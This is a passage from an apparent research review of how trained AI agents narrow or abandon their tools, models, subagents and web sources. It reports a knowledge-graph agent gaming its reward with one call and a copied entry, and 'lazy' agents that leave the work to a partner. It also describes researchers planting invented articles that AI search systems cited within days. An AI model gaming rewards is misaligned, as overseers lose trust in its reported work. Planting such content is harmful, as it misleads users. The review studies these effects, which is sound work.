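The first condition is that the cue makes the agent much more likely to use the tool. The second is that the tool gives no advantage on that question. The tool doesn't have to do harm, because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly.

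After training, the agent receives the same mathematics problem with and without the cue, and the cue's effect is the difference in how often the agent searches. Three cues attached to factual questions in training had the following effects on mathematics problems.

| Cue | Searches on DeepMath, without → with cue | Searches on GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Source label naming a web index | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
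| Instruction on formatting the answer | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not in the training data. When the researchers trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue at test time raised searches by at most 1.8 points, so the cues in training caused the needless searches.

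Accuracy isn't a reliable sign of the problem. With the web index label, the agent searched on 40% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. A developer who checked only final answers could easily miss that effect. The formatting instruction led to fewer searches but a much larger drop in accuracy, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Programming-related cues added to the mathematics problems had no comparable effect. They raised needless Python calls on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and the differences were almost as large in runs without cues. Yang and colleagues link this to how well the agent had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. On this account, the agent can associate a cue only with a tool it has already learned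 to use.

Another possible explanation was that the programming cues suggested Python less strongly than the search cues suggested searching, so the researchers swapped the cues. Programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had mastered that task. Search cues on the mathematics problems produced no meaningful increase in Python calls. A strong effect appeared only when the agent had learned the task and the cue's meaning matched the tool.

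The role of mastery is less certain than the role of meaning. No run tested a well-learned Python tool, so the difference could come from something else about Python or mathematics. Flat accuracy also doesn't prove that the agent used Python badly, since it may already have been solving every problem it could. Each condition had only one run of one model.

The strength of the association also mattered. When the cue was the formatting instruction, needless searches on DeepMath rose by 11.7 points if 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but did not rise if 70% were. In the earlier example of a misleading cue, the best tool came first in the list in 95% of training tasks. That is well above both levels, although the level needed to produce the effect may differ for other cues and longer training.

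As a remedy, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each unnecessary call:

total reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each call is necessary. With this penalty, searches on the mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less with or without the cue, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. But these problems need almost no searching, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would still search enough when it needed to.

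The penalty could also lead an agent to depend on one source, which is what a developer wants to avoid. The judge's instructions list double-checking as unnecessary. In the earlier worked example, consulting two more sources raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. If the judge counted those two calls as unnecessary, the reward would fall by a full point, as much as for a wrong answer.

### Agents that stop using their tools

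Training can also lead an agent to almost stop using a tool. In the run by Kim and colleagues described earlier, use of the zoom tool fell from about 20% of attempts to about 2% while accuracy rose to 59.2%. With a reward for tool use, accuracy reached only 59.9%. The rewarded agent zoomed about three times as often per question, but it looked at much the same parts of the image across repeated attempts.

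Kim and colleagues then rewarded variety with an entropy bonus, which applies only when the model's token entropy falls below a target of 0.9 and grows with the shortfall. Accuracy reached 62.9%, and the agent zoomed in on more varied regions during training, but tool use still fell to about 3%. When they banned zooming and kept the bonus, accuracy was only 57.8%, so the gain depended on having the tool during training. They compare the tool to scaffolding, which helps the agent learn and then becomes unnecessary.

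The entropy bonus therefore helped the agent answer more questions correctly but did not preserve its tool use, so it rarely takes a closer look that might expose a mistake. The same pattern appeared with a different agent that had several image tools and answered questions about medical images. Its tool use fell with both ordinary training and the entropy bonus, and the bonus again gave the highest accuracy, though by a small margin.

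Agents can keep using tools even when the reward covers only accuracy. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) found that models often fell back on text-only reasoning if training rewarded answers from the start, or rewarded tools and answers together. The researchers instead trained the model in two stages. The first rewarded only correct handling of the tools, such as zooming in on the right region or turning a rotated page upright. The second rewarded only answers and their format, and the model typically called tools more often as this stage went on.

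The two-stage agent scored 77.3% on a test of rotated and mirrored documents, compared with 62.6% for an agent trained only on answers. The two scored about the same on questions about tables, where the images were upright. This fits the earlier point that a tool can look worse than it is when an agent hasn't practiced using it.

The two-stage agent still favoured one tool for some kinds of task. On documents, it split most of its calls about evenly among zooming, rotating and flipping, for an effective number of 3.3 tools. On spatial questions, 89.8% of its calls were zooms, for an effective number of 1.5. That preference may be reasonable, since rotating an upright photograph seldom helps. Dong and colleagues report that the agent combined different tools in 82% of the spatial cases.

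Abandonment and reward gaming can look alike in a record of tool calls. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using Freebase, a database of linked facts. The agent had four commands for following links between entries, and a failed command returned an empty list without explanation. Their main measure, correct-via-tool, is the fraction of test questions that the agent answers correctly with a database entry in its answer.

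With one reward, this fraction rose from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 training steps, then fell to zero within the next 50. The agent's calls dropped from three per question to one. Its exact-match accuracy also fell, from 39.5% to zero, so it had not successfully switched to using its own memory. The same collapse occurred with four random seeds.

Part of the reward measured the fraction of calls that returned an entry appearing in the answer. An agent could get full credit for this part by making one call, copying any entry from the reply and stopping. Two further experiments support this explanation. The collapse still happened when informative error messages replaced the empty lists. Requiring at least two different successful calls before giving the credit prevented it in three runs until they ended, between steps 300 and 400.

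Another reward in the same study produced a better example of reliance on memory. The agent made exactly one call per question, always to the only command that never returned an empty result. The study classified 1,136 of the agent's correct answers as coming from memory and one as coming through the tool. With 16 attempts per question, the agent did no better with tools than without them. The command therefore received every call but had almost no effect on the answers. Agents trained from the same starting point with other rewards made two to three calls per question, so the reward shaped this habit.

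Sun and Kazakov also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Base, with a reward that gave credit for tool use. The share of its attempts that used a tool still fell from 44.4% to 0.1% within 50 steps. Unlike the agent that collapsed, this one learned to answer more questions without its tools, and its exact-match accuracy rose from 28.4% to 34.5% by step 100.

### Where reinforcement learning is the cause

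The tests of equivalent tools, repeated use and code show that narrow preferences exist, but they don't separate the effects of pretraining, imitation of examples and reinforcement learning, which developers often combine. Blankenstein and colleagues leave the effect of training on human preferences to future work.

Because the cue experiment compares runs that differ in the cue, it shows that reinforcement learning can cause a bad tool choice. But a bad tool choice isn't the same as narrowing. If an agent would have used only Python and a cue makes it search as well, its effective number of tools rises.

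The clearest cases of narrowing are the visual agents and the Llama model, which answered both with and without tools at the start of reinforcement learning but hardly used tools by the end. The agent that sent every call to a single database command also narrowed its choice, but its four commands were parts of one source. None of these experiments gave an agent several interchangeable outside sources and recorded it settling on one during training. The genomic experiment by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer, but its tools differed in usefulness.

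### Whether memory counts as a channel

An agent that abandons its tools depends on a single source if the model's memory counts as a channel, and there are good reasons to count it. What a model remembers can be wrong, out of date or planted by someone who tampered with the training data, and every copy of the model has the same errors. An outage can't cut the agent off from the model's memory, but the agent also can't replace that memory as it could a faulty search tool.

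An agent's reliance on memory is hard to measure because memory plays a part in every answer. The agent uses it to word a search and to interpret the reply, so researchers have no separate calls to count. They also can't easily change what memory supplies for one question, the way they can change a tool's reply. They can, however, remove the tools and measure how much accuracy falls.

Comparing an agent's accuracy with and without its tools can contradict a simple count of the answers that came through them. Sun and Kazakov classified 1,203 correct answers from their most accurate seven-billion-parameter agent as coming from memory and only 205 as coming through the tool. But on a sample of 200 questions with 16 attempts each, the agent solved 48.0% with its tools and 36.5% without them. An answer counts as coming through the tool only if it contains a returned entry word for word, so the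 classification can miss replies that helped in other ways.

A visual agent that stops zooming still has the original image, so it relies on its first look at that image as well as on what it remembers from training. An error in that first look can go uncorrected even if everything the agent remembers is true.

An agent can look far more diversified than it is if its memory isn't counted as a channel. Suppose an agent answers 97% of questions without a tool and divides the rest equally among three tools. Its effective number of channels is 3 if only tool calls count, but 1.18 if each answer without a tool also counts as a use of memory.

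Relying heavily on memory can still be warranted, and a fixed set of training questions will often make it seem so. The answers in the Freebase experiments didn't change during training, so facts the model already knew stayed correct. An agent that learns to skip its tools under those conditions may keep skipping them after the facts change. Tool dropout, which withholds tools at random during training, could strengthen the habit because memory is always available.

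## Which models and subagents get the work

An agent can also hand a question to another model instead of searching or answering from its own memory. The work can then become concentrated in one model or agent. A router may send every query to the same model, an orchestrator (a model that splits a task and assigns the parts) may keep choosing the same subagent, or one agent may do work that its developers meant several to share.

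Most routers learn from stored records of how each model answered, not by reinforcement learning, so the evidence about them applies to trained agents mainly by analogy. The evidence on orchestrators and subagents is more direct, but there is less of it.

### Routers that choose the strongest model

A router is supposed to send easy queries to cheap models and save the expensive ones for hard queries. *When Routing Collapses* (2026) found that as the user's budget grew, existing routers defaulted to the most capable and most expensive model, even when cheaper ones would have been good enough. It attributed this to a mismatch between how routers are trained and how they are used. Many routers learn to predict a score for each model, but the choice depends only on which score is highest. Suppose two models have true success rates of 85% and 84%, and the router predicts 84% and 85%. Each prediction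 is off by only one point, but the router picks the worse model.

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), a revised version of the same paper, concluded that such errors can't explain the pattern on their own. Symmetric errors flip choices in both directions, so a router facing two equally good models would pick the expensive one only about half the time. The overspending also requires a persistent preference for costly models. For example, if the errors in each model's predicted success rate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the router also overestimates the expensive model's success rate by 5 points, it will pick that model 88% of the time. A tight budget hides this preference by ruling out the expensive model, but the router chooses that model once the budget allows it.

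EquiRouter, the proposed replacement, learns from pairs of models. For each training query, it should rank the model with the better answer higher, and if two answers are equally good, it should rank the cheaper model higher. When model i should outrank model j, the loss for that pair is

log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where s is the router's score. The loss shrinks as the preferred model's lead grows. Ordinary score prediction lacks this pressure in a tie. If both models answer correctly, both have a target of 1, and nothing in the targets favours the cheaper one.

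Lai and colleagues measured the least each router had to spend to match the accuracy of the strongest single model, as a percentage of the cost of always using that model. On one text benchmark, EquiRouter needed 89%, the best competitor needed 98%, and most others never matched the strongest model at any budget. Across four benchmarks, EquiRouter needed between 78% and 95%, a modest saving.

Most of the improvement didn't come from the rule for ties, since removing that rule alone raised the cost by at most 1.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole ranking objective with score prediction did more damage, as the router then failed to match the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks. This fits the original diagnosis better than the revised one. But three other routers that learn from comparisons also failed on most of the benchmarks, so learning a ranking isn't enough.

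*Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses "routing collapse" differently, to mean poor performance on new queries when a router can't tell a reliable model from one that got a training query right by luck. It also focuses on ties, but favours the model with the better record on similar queries instead of the cheaper one. This rule can also concentrate the work, because the published formula applies a softmax to each model's number of correct answers in a cluster of similar queries. Taken literally, the formula gives a model with 60 correct answers more than 99% of the weight against one with 55.

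### Learning only from the chosen model

A deployed router usually sees how well the chosen model did, but not what the others would have answered. In RouterWorld, Li and colleagues tested the effect of this missing information with seven models of 2 to 235 billion parameters. They trained routers either on the outcomes of all seven models for every query or on the outcome of one randomly chosen model per query. The table gives the percentage of queries for which each router picked a model that answered correctly, and the percentage for which it picked the fastest such model.

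| Router | All outcomes: correct | All outcomes: fastest correct | One outcome: correct | One outcome: fastest correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest model | 89.1% | 9.1% | 89.1% | 9.1% |
| Avenger, which ranks models within clusters of similar queries | 45.9% | 32.4% | 89.1% | 9.1% |
| BaRP, trained by policy gradient | 76.6% | 21.5% | 88.6% | 9.7% |
| Fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters | 54.2% | 39.6% | 84.6% | 15.9% |

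With limited feedback, Avenger sent every query to the largest model, and BaRP sent nearly all of them there. Li and colleagues explain that a router without comparisons between models can't determine whether a faster model would also have been right, so it defaults to the largest model as the safer choice.

However, the training targets also differed between the two conditions. Most routers learned to predict the fastest correct model when all outcomes were available. With only one outcome per query, most trained only on the correct answers and learned to predict which model had produced each one, regardless of speed. Judging by the models' test accuracy, about 27% of those correct answers would come from the largest model and 10% from the smallest. A router that learned nothing from the queries and always predicted the most common label would therefore send every query to the largest model.

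Whether this is a fault depends on how much speed matters. The collapsed Avenger was right nearly twice as often as the version with full information, so a user who wanted correct answers and could wait would prefer it.

Li and colleagues also ran a five-round version in which each router's choices determined its later training data. Most routers barely improved. The exception was BaRP, whose combined score for accuracy and speed rose from 0.294 to 0.320. A preference can pass from one system to the next through logs. In another test, routers trained on an earlier selector's logs largely copied its balance of accuracy and speed, and none beat its combined score.

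Some routers also collapsed onto a single model in tasks with many steps, such as online shopping and simulated housework. Li and colleagues call this collapse "rational given the reward structure". They argue that the strongest model is the most accurate and the quickest overall because it plans better and finishes in fewer steps. On the household tasks, it needed a median of 18 steps, compared with 50 for a smaller model.

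Their own results weaken the argument. In a pool of three models, the favourite was the best single choice for accuracy, and always choosing it succeeded on 68.0% of tasks. The best router with the same limited feedback succeeded on 78.5%. That router also picked the fastest successful model more often, 57.4% of the time against 38.9%. In a pool of six, the supposedly quickest model had the longest median time per task.

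BaRP's result in the larger pool is harder to defend because its scores with limited feedback exactly matched those of always choosing the weakest model. That model succeeded on 22.9% of tasks, compared with 60.4% for the strongest. BaRP is the only router here trained with a form of reinforcement learning, although it learned from a fixed log and couldn't try other models. The weakest model was also the fastest, so the reward for speed may have contributed to the result.

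### Collapse onto the cheapest model

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) found routers collapsing in the opposite direction, towards the cheapest model. They used four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model and labelled each query with the smallest model whose answer received full marks from an AI judge. The smallest of the four was the label for 79.3% of the training queries. Three kinds of router, from a simple regression to a fine-tuned language model, learned to choose it almost every time.

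Two checks trace the collapse to this imbalance. Replacing each query's description with random numbers left label accuracy at 79.3%, and so did shuffling the labels. When Garg and Sagtani gave rare labels more weight, the router used all four models and correctly identified 54.8% of the queries that needed the largest one. Its overall label accuracy fell to 41.6%, so a developer looking only at that number would have preferred the collapsed router.

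The paper reports that the collapsed router scored 78.7% on general instructions, against a possible 86.6% with perfect routing. The gap may be larger, because the paper also reports that the smallest model earns full marks on only 66.4% of these queries, and a router that nearly always picks that model can't do much better. The 78.7% may measure agreement with the labels instead of the quality of the answers. With 66.4% as the router's score, the gap is about 20 percentage points instead of 7.9.

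The loss is greatest on specialised questions. On medical exam questions, the smallest model chose the right option 42.9% of the time and the largest 83.3%. When asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy should receive, the smallest model answered "Rickets", a disease the supplement prevents. Garg and Sagtani report that two larger models answered correctly, but the router had sent the question to the smallest.

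The judge can also distort the labels. On a set of general knowledge questions, the largest model chose the correct option 28.9 points more often than the smallest. The judge's marks for it were only 15.9 points higher, partly because the judge often marked down its correct answers. A router trained on those marks would underestimate the benefit of using the larger model.

### Orchestrators with a favourite

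An orchestrator repeatedly chooses models within a task and can combine their replies. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) first tested how off-the-shelf models behave in this role with only written instructions. They gave GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. Each could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two open models with 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B delegated to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, while GPT-5 called either GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini in 98%.

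The main text describes GPT-5 as overusing its own relatives and Qwen3-8B as defaulting to the strongest model regardless of cost, but an appendix swaps the two labels. The pilot can't fully separate these tendencies, because GPT-5's relatives were also the strongest models available. Self-preference is clearer in a larger test on three benchmarks, where Llama-3.3-70B made 57% of its model calls to another copy of itself even though GPT-5 was available.

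The table summarises that larger test, which offered seven models, search and a code interpreter. The shares and effective numbers are computed from the published call counts and cover only calls to models. Cost is the average per question over two of the benchmarks.

| Orchestrator | Most-called model and its share | Effective number of models | Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam | Cost (US cents) |
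|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5, 86% | 1.8 | 34.6% | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini, 66% | 2.1 | 21.2% | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5, 71% | 2.4 | 30.6% | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B, 57% | 3.1 | 19.7% | 19.7 |
| Orchestrator-8B, after training | GPT-5-mini, 35% | 3.7 | 37.1% | 9.2 |

Concentration alone doesn't predict accuracy here. Claude was the most concentrated of the five and the second most accurate, because the model it used most was a strong one. GPT-5 relied most on a weaker model and did badly. Being able to delegate to other models lowered its accuracy by 14 points from the 35.1% it scored with only search and a code interpreter.

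Su and colleagues made Orchestrator-8B by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, so those two rows compare the same model before and after training. Calls to GPT-5 fell from 6.0 per task to 1.6, and the effective number of models rose from 2.4 to 3.7. Reinforcement learning broadened the choice of models in this case, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

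The reward is one plausible cause. A wrong attempt gets zero. A right attempt gets a weighted sum of scores for correctness, price, time and use of the user's preferred tools, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the attempts at that task. If all the attempts are right, the correctness score no longer distinguishes them, but the price score still runs from 0 for the most expensive to 1 for the cheapest. The orchestrator would learn nothing from such a group if the reward depended only on the outcome.

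Price can guide the orchestrator only if some attempts use cheaper models. The training encouraged this by offering a random subset of the tools for each task and varying their prices. When GPT-5 wasn't in the subset, the orchestrator had to try something else. The preference score can also push the orchestrator to rely on fewer tools and models if the user wants that. In one example, a company employee with confidential files asks the orchestrator to avoid outside services, so the reward favours local search and models the company can run itself.

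### One agent doing all the work

An orchestrator can also stop delegating. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Kimi Team, calls this serial collapse. The orchestrator can create subagents that work in parallel, but training could leave it in a local optimum where it does all the work itself.

As with the research agent's paper database, lack of practice can make the better option look worse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks when it works alone, but on only 50% when it first tries to divide the work. The Kimi Team's reward adds two temporary terms that encourage delegation:

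reward = λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × subtasks finished + quality of the final result

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. In the example, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the value of delegating from 0.5 to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone. But an orchestrator could collect this bonus by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, which the report calls spurious parallelism. The second term therefore rewards it for subtasks the subagents complete.

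Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counts. If the bonus disappeared too early, while delegation still succeeded less than 60% of the time, the agent in the example would go back to working alone.

A time limit gives a more lasting reason to delegate. The Kimi Team measures time in critical steps. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 5, 8 and 10 steps in parallel, the stage takes 11 critical steps. A single agent doing the same work in sequence would need 23. Adding subagents helps only if it reduces the number of steps the slowest one takes. The training tasks also included broad searches and long documents that one agent could hardly finish within the limit.

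This training updated only the orchestrator and left the subagents' weights fixed. This avoids the self-reinforcing loop of mixture-of-experts networks, and it avoids rewarding or penalising a subagent for a result that another one caused.

Parallel work increased gradually during training, along with accuracy. On broad search tasks, the finished system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures support delegation but don't measure how often serial collapse would occur without the bonus. Parallel work also doesn't necessarily provide a check on errors, because if each subagent handles a different part of the question, each part still depends on one subagent.

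Two agents can take equal numbers of turns while one does nearly all the useful work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls this lazy agent behaviour. It studied pairs trained by reinforcement learning, in which one agent plans and monitors the work and the other carries out the reasoning. Counting turns can't reveal the problem because the agents alternate, so the study measured a turn's influence by suppressing the model's attention to it and recording how much the probabilities of the following text changed. A small change means the turn had little influence. This measure is closer to what this report calls reliance than to what it calls share.

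The study traces the imbalance to the training objective, which divides each attempt's total by its number of turns. If two successful attempts have the same advantage but one takes two turns and the other four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter attempt and 1/4 in the longer one. Training therefore favours successful attempts that end quickly, and an agent can help end the exchange by contributing little and letting its partner finish.

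The proposed fix removes this division and rewards turns that influence what follows. It averages the influence of similar turns across different attempts because a single measurement is noisy. It also lets the reasoning agent discard earlier output and start again, since closer collaboration can leave that agent stuck on its partner's mistakes or its own. Influence only partly indicates usefulness, because a bad plan also has high influence if the other agent follows it faithfully.

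### What separates specialisation from collapse

Training the orchestrator E3-Orch raised the cheap model's share of the work on two benchmarks and lowered it from 55% to 32% on a third. A general preference for cheap or strong models would tend to move all three shares in the same direction. The mixed result is consistent with an orchestrator that adapts to the task, although the shares alone don't show whether each change was an improvement.

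Whether specialisation is worthwhile depends first on what the reward measures. Suppose 70% of questions are easy and 30% are hard. A cheap model correctly answers 95% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, while a strong model correctly answers 97% and 80%. Each call deducts 0.01 from the reward for the cheap model and 0.05 for the strong one.

| Policy | Reward for accuracy alone | Reward after the cost of calls |
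|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap model | 0.725 | 0.715 |
| Always the strong model | 0.919 | 0.869 |
| Cheap model for easy questions, strong model for hard ones | 0.905 | 0.883 |

If the reward depends only on accuracy, sending every question to the strong model is the best of these policies, and training that produces this policy has worked as intended. If the reward also includes cost, dividing the questions among the models is better. A developer who wants models to specialise therefore needs a reward that also depends on price or speed, or a pool in which different models are best at different things.

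The router must also be able to identify easy questions. If it can't, the strong model is the best choice for every question even after costs, since 0.869 is well above 0.715. Using one model is then warranted given the information the router has, although better information about the question would allow a better policy.

To find the better policy, the router needs outcomes from both models on the same kinds of question, from stored records or continued trials. Those outcomes must also be accurate, because a judge that underrates the strong model's answers to hard questions can make the cheap model look good enough for everything.

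As with tools, a router can send most of its work to one model without having collapsed. A fairer test compares the router with the best single model and with the best choice for each recognisable type of question, using the same reward. In the three-model version of RouterWorld, always using the favourite did 10.5 points worse than the best router with the same feedback, which is evidence of collapse. An accuracy-only router that always chose the strong model in the table above would still pass the test.

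## Which sources AI search systems cite

An agent that has chosen a web search tool still has to choose which websites to use. AI search systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions with links to web pages, so outsiders can count how often they cite each site. The counts come from finished products whose training is mostly undisclosed.

### How concentrated the citations are

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 real user questions about politics, health and the environment to four systems. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, led by Wikipedia with 3.6%. Of all cited sites, 59.1% appeared only once.

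In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 German questions about phone plans, house sales, running shoes and laptops to four systems almost daily from January to March 2026. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.715. Schulte is affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, which supplied the daily data.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from users' conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% of those from Google's and 28.5% of those from Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations.

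| System | Top 25 sites' share, Allaham and Diakopoulos | Gini, same study | Gini, Schulte and colleagues | Gini for news only, Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 29.9% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemini (Google) | 27.9% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Copilot | 15.6% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Google AI Mode | – | – | 0.78 | – |

The studies differ on which system's citations are most concentrated. ChatGPT has a higher Gini than Gemini in two of them and a lower one in the third. Even within the first study, Perplexity's top 25 sites get the largest share of citations, but its Gini is the second-lowest.

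### Why the Gini values can't be compared

A long tail of rarely cited sites raises the Gini coefficient, even though it makes a system less dependent on the sites it cites most. Suppose a system cites ten sites ten times each, which gives a Gini of 0. If it also cites 100 other sites once each, the Gini rises to 0.41, but the largest share of citations held by any site falls from 10% to 5%, and the effective number of sites rises from 10 to 63.

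Yang found this pattern in the news data. Perplexity's models had a higher Gini than Google's even though their top 20 outlets had a smaller share of the citations, and Yang attributes much of the difference to Perplexity citing more outlets (1,430, compared with Google's 881). Perplexity's Gini for news was 0.77, but its top 20 outlets had just over a quarter of the citations. A high Gini therefore doesn't mean that a handful of sites gets most of the citations, so the average of 0.715 that Schulte and colleagues report isn't enough to support their conclusion that a handful does.

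The coefficient also depends on how many answers the researchers collect. If a system cites Wikipedia and one site it has never cited before in every answer, Wikipedia's share is always 50%, but the Gini rises from 0.30 after four answers to 0.49 after 99. Asking the same questions every day has a similar effect, because a regular source can collect dozens of citations while others appear only once. Pooling systems can also raise the figure. In the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the combined Gini was 0.68, higher than that of any of the four systems separately.

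This matters for the main evidence on the other side, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compared six AI systems with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. All six had lower Gini values than the traditional engines. The difference was statistically significant for Gemini and Grok against both engines, and for ChatGPT only against Google. For Copilot, Perplexity and Google AI Mode, it could easily have arisen by chance.

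The AI systems also cited fewer pages, averaging 4.3 per answer compared with 10.3 on a page of traditional results. Grok and Gemini, the two systems with the clearest differences, cited nothing in 82% and 38% of their answers, respectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the low citation counts may partly explain those differences. Their statistical test resampled the queries, which doesn't remove the gap in citation counts. Drawing an equal number of citations at random from each system before computing the Gini would remove it.

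Readers could learn little about individual answers from even a sound comparison of citation totals, because each answer may depend on one site. Gemini had one of the lower Gini values, but 41% of its citations to sites with a credibility rating went to Wikipedia, and 62% of its answers cited only one rated site.

### Owners' sites and new posts

Some systems favour sites owned by their parent company. In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions in Chinese and English to ten systems and collected 17,211 citations (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). The top 20 sites' share of citations ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin. The researchers then compared how often three Chinese systems cited their owners' sites with how often the other systems cited the same sites.

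| System and owner | Citations to the owner's sites | Multiple of the rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 24.4% | 13.7 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 25.9% | 13.5 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 14.2% | 6.3 |

The multiples may overstate the effect of ownership. Four of the ten systems mainly serve English speakers, and their most-cited sites overlap less with those of the Chinese systems, which may lower the rate at which other systems cite a company's sites. But this divide can't fully explain them, because Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao received 20% of Wenxin's citations and none from the other nine systems, five of which are also Chinese.

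Many frequently cited sites let almost anyone publish. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to such sites. Both steps were easy or moderately difficult on 15 of them. The researchers then published 27 articles on nine platforms that the AI search systems already cited often. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion. They contained distinctive phrases or numbers, called markers, that the researchers could look for in later answers.

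Within seven days, eight of the ten systems had cited an article about the invented concept. Doubao did so within a day. After the researchers deleted the articles on day 11, Doubao and several other systems kept citing them for days. Results were similar for ten other invented topics, and at least one system produced a citation or a marker for nine of them.

Where articles were posted affected citation more than how many were posted. In all five matched pairs, the article on the frequently cited platform surfaced first. The best result on a rarely cited platform took 20 posts, and none of the 40 posts on a self-hosted blog was cited within a week. Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and Doubao cited one of them within the next hour.

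It is easiest to get an article cited when its topic is invented, because no other pages cover that topic. Once a system had cited one of the articles, it cited them in 62.9% of its later answers about the invented concept, but in only 18.8% of those about the opinion topic, which people had already discussed widely.

### The index, the model and the sites themselves

A site may receive many citations because the search index behind the system returns it often, because the model tends to choose it over other results, or because it is better than the alternatives. Citation counts combine all three effects, so researchers have to hold two constant and change the third to separate them.

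In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent answer the same 100 hard questions three times, once each with search results from Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. The agent's instructions and its tool for opening pages stayed the same.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions where the search results alone contained enough to answer | 30 | 16 | 16 |
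| Questions where the agent opened a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Typical amount of search-result text per question (tokens) | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

The agent saw different evidence with each provider, though a developer who looked only at accuracy would have treated them as interchangeable. At least one of the three runs was right on 44 of the 100 questions. Some of the gain over a single run may come from chance, since repeated runs with one provider can also solve different questions. 100 questions are also too few to rule out a real difference in accuracy of up to about nine points between Brave and Tavily.

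Other agents' performance depends more on the search provider. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), an agent's success rate on the GAIA benchmark was 57.0% with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. Tavily adds a summary written by a language model to its results.

Neither experiment measured how concentrated citations were, but the same design could. If the sites an agent cited most changed with the provider, the cause would be the index, and if they stayed the same, it would be the model or the sites themselves.

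Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 AI search answers to commercial questions over 90 days, then re-ran 651 of the questions through the systems' APIs to see what each search returned. For ChatGPT, which they tested using a small GPT-5.4 model, all 22,315 cited links they checked had come from its own search. A page that the search doesn't return therefore has practically no chance of being cited.

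How often and how high a page appeared in those searches explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. Page properties, such as length and how well the page matched the questions, explained 2.8%. Because the comparison is only between pages of the same website, it doesn't show why ChatGPT favours a particular site.

To measure the model's own preference, Chen and Koudas turned off search and asked which sites it would recommend for each question. Among pages with the same rank in the search results, those from recommended sites had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. Recommended sites received 47% of ChatGPT's citations, compared with 25% when they checked the citations against the list for a different question. But a model may recommend a site because it is good, so these results don't separate preference from quality.

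The index and the model also influence each other. ChatGPT included a brand's name in its search queries 67% of the time when the model already associated the brand with the question, and 11% of the time otherwise. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT the same eight sources in different orders. It cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. The order had no such effect on Gemini's model.

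To tell whether a model favors certain names or better content, researchers need to show it the same content under different names. Chen and Koudas gave the models short product descriptions and excerpts from outside publishers, with brand and publisher names either visible or hidden. Showing the brand names changed the product rankings 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did for ChatGPT's model, and 3.3 times as much for Gemini's. Showing the publisher names had much less effect, at 1.3 and 1.6 times.

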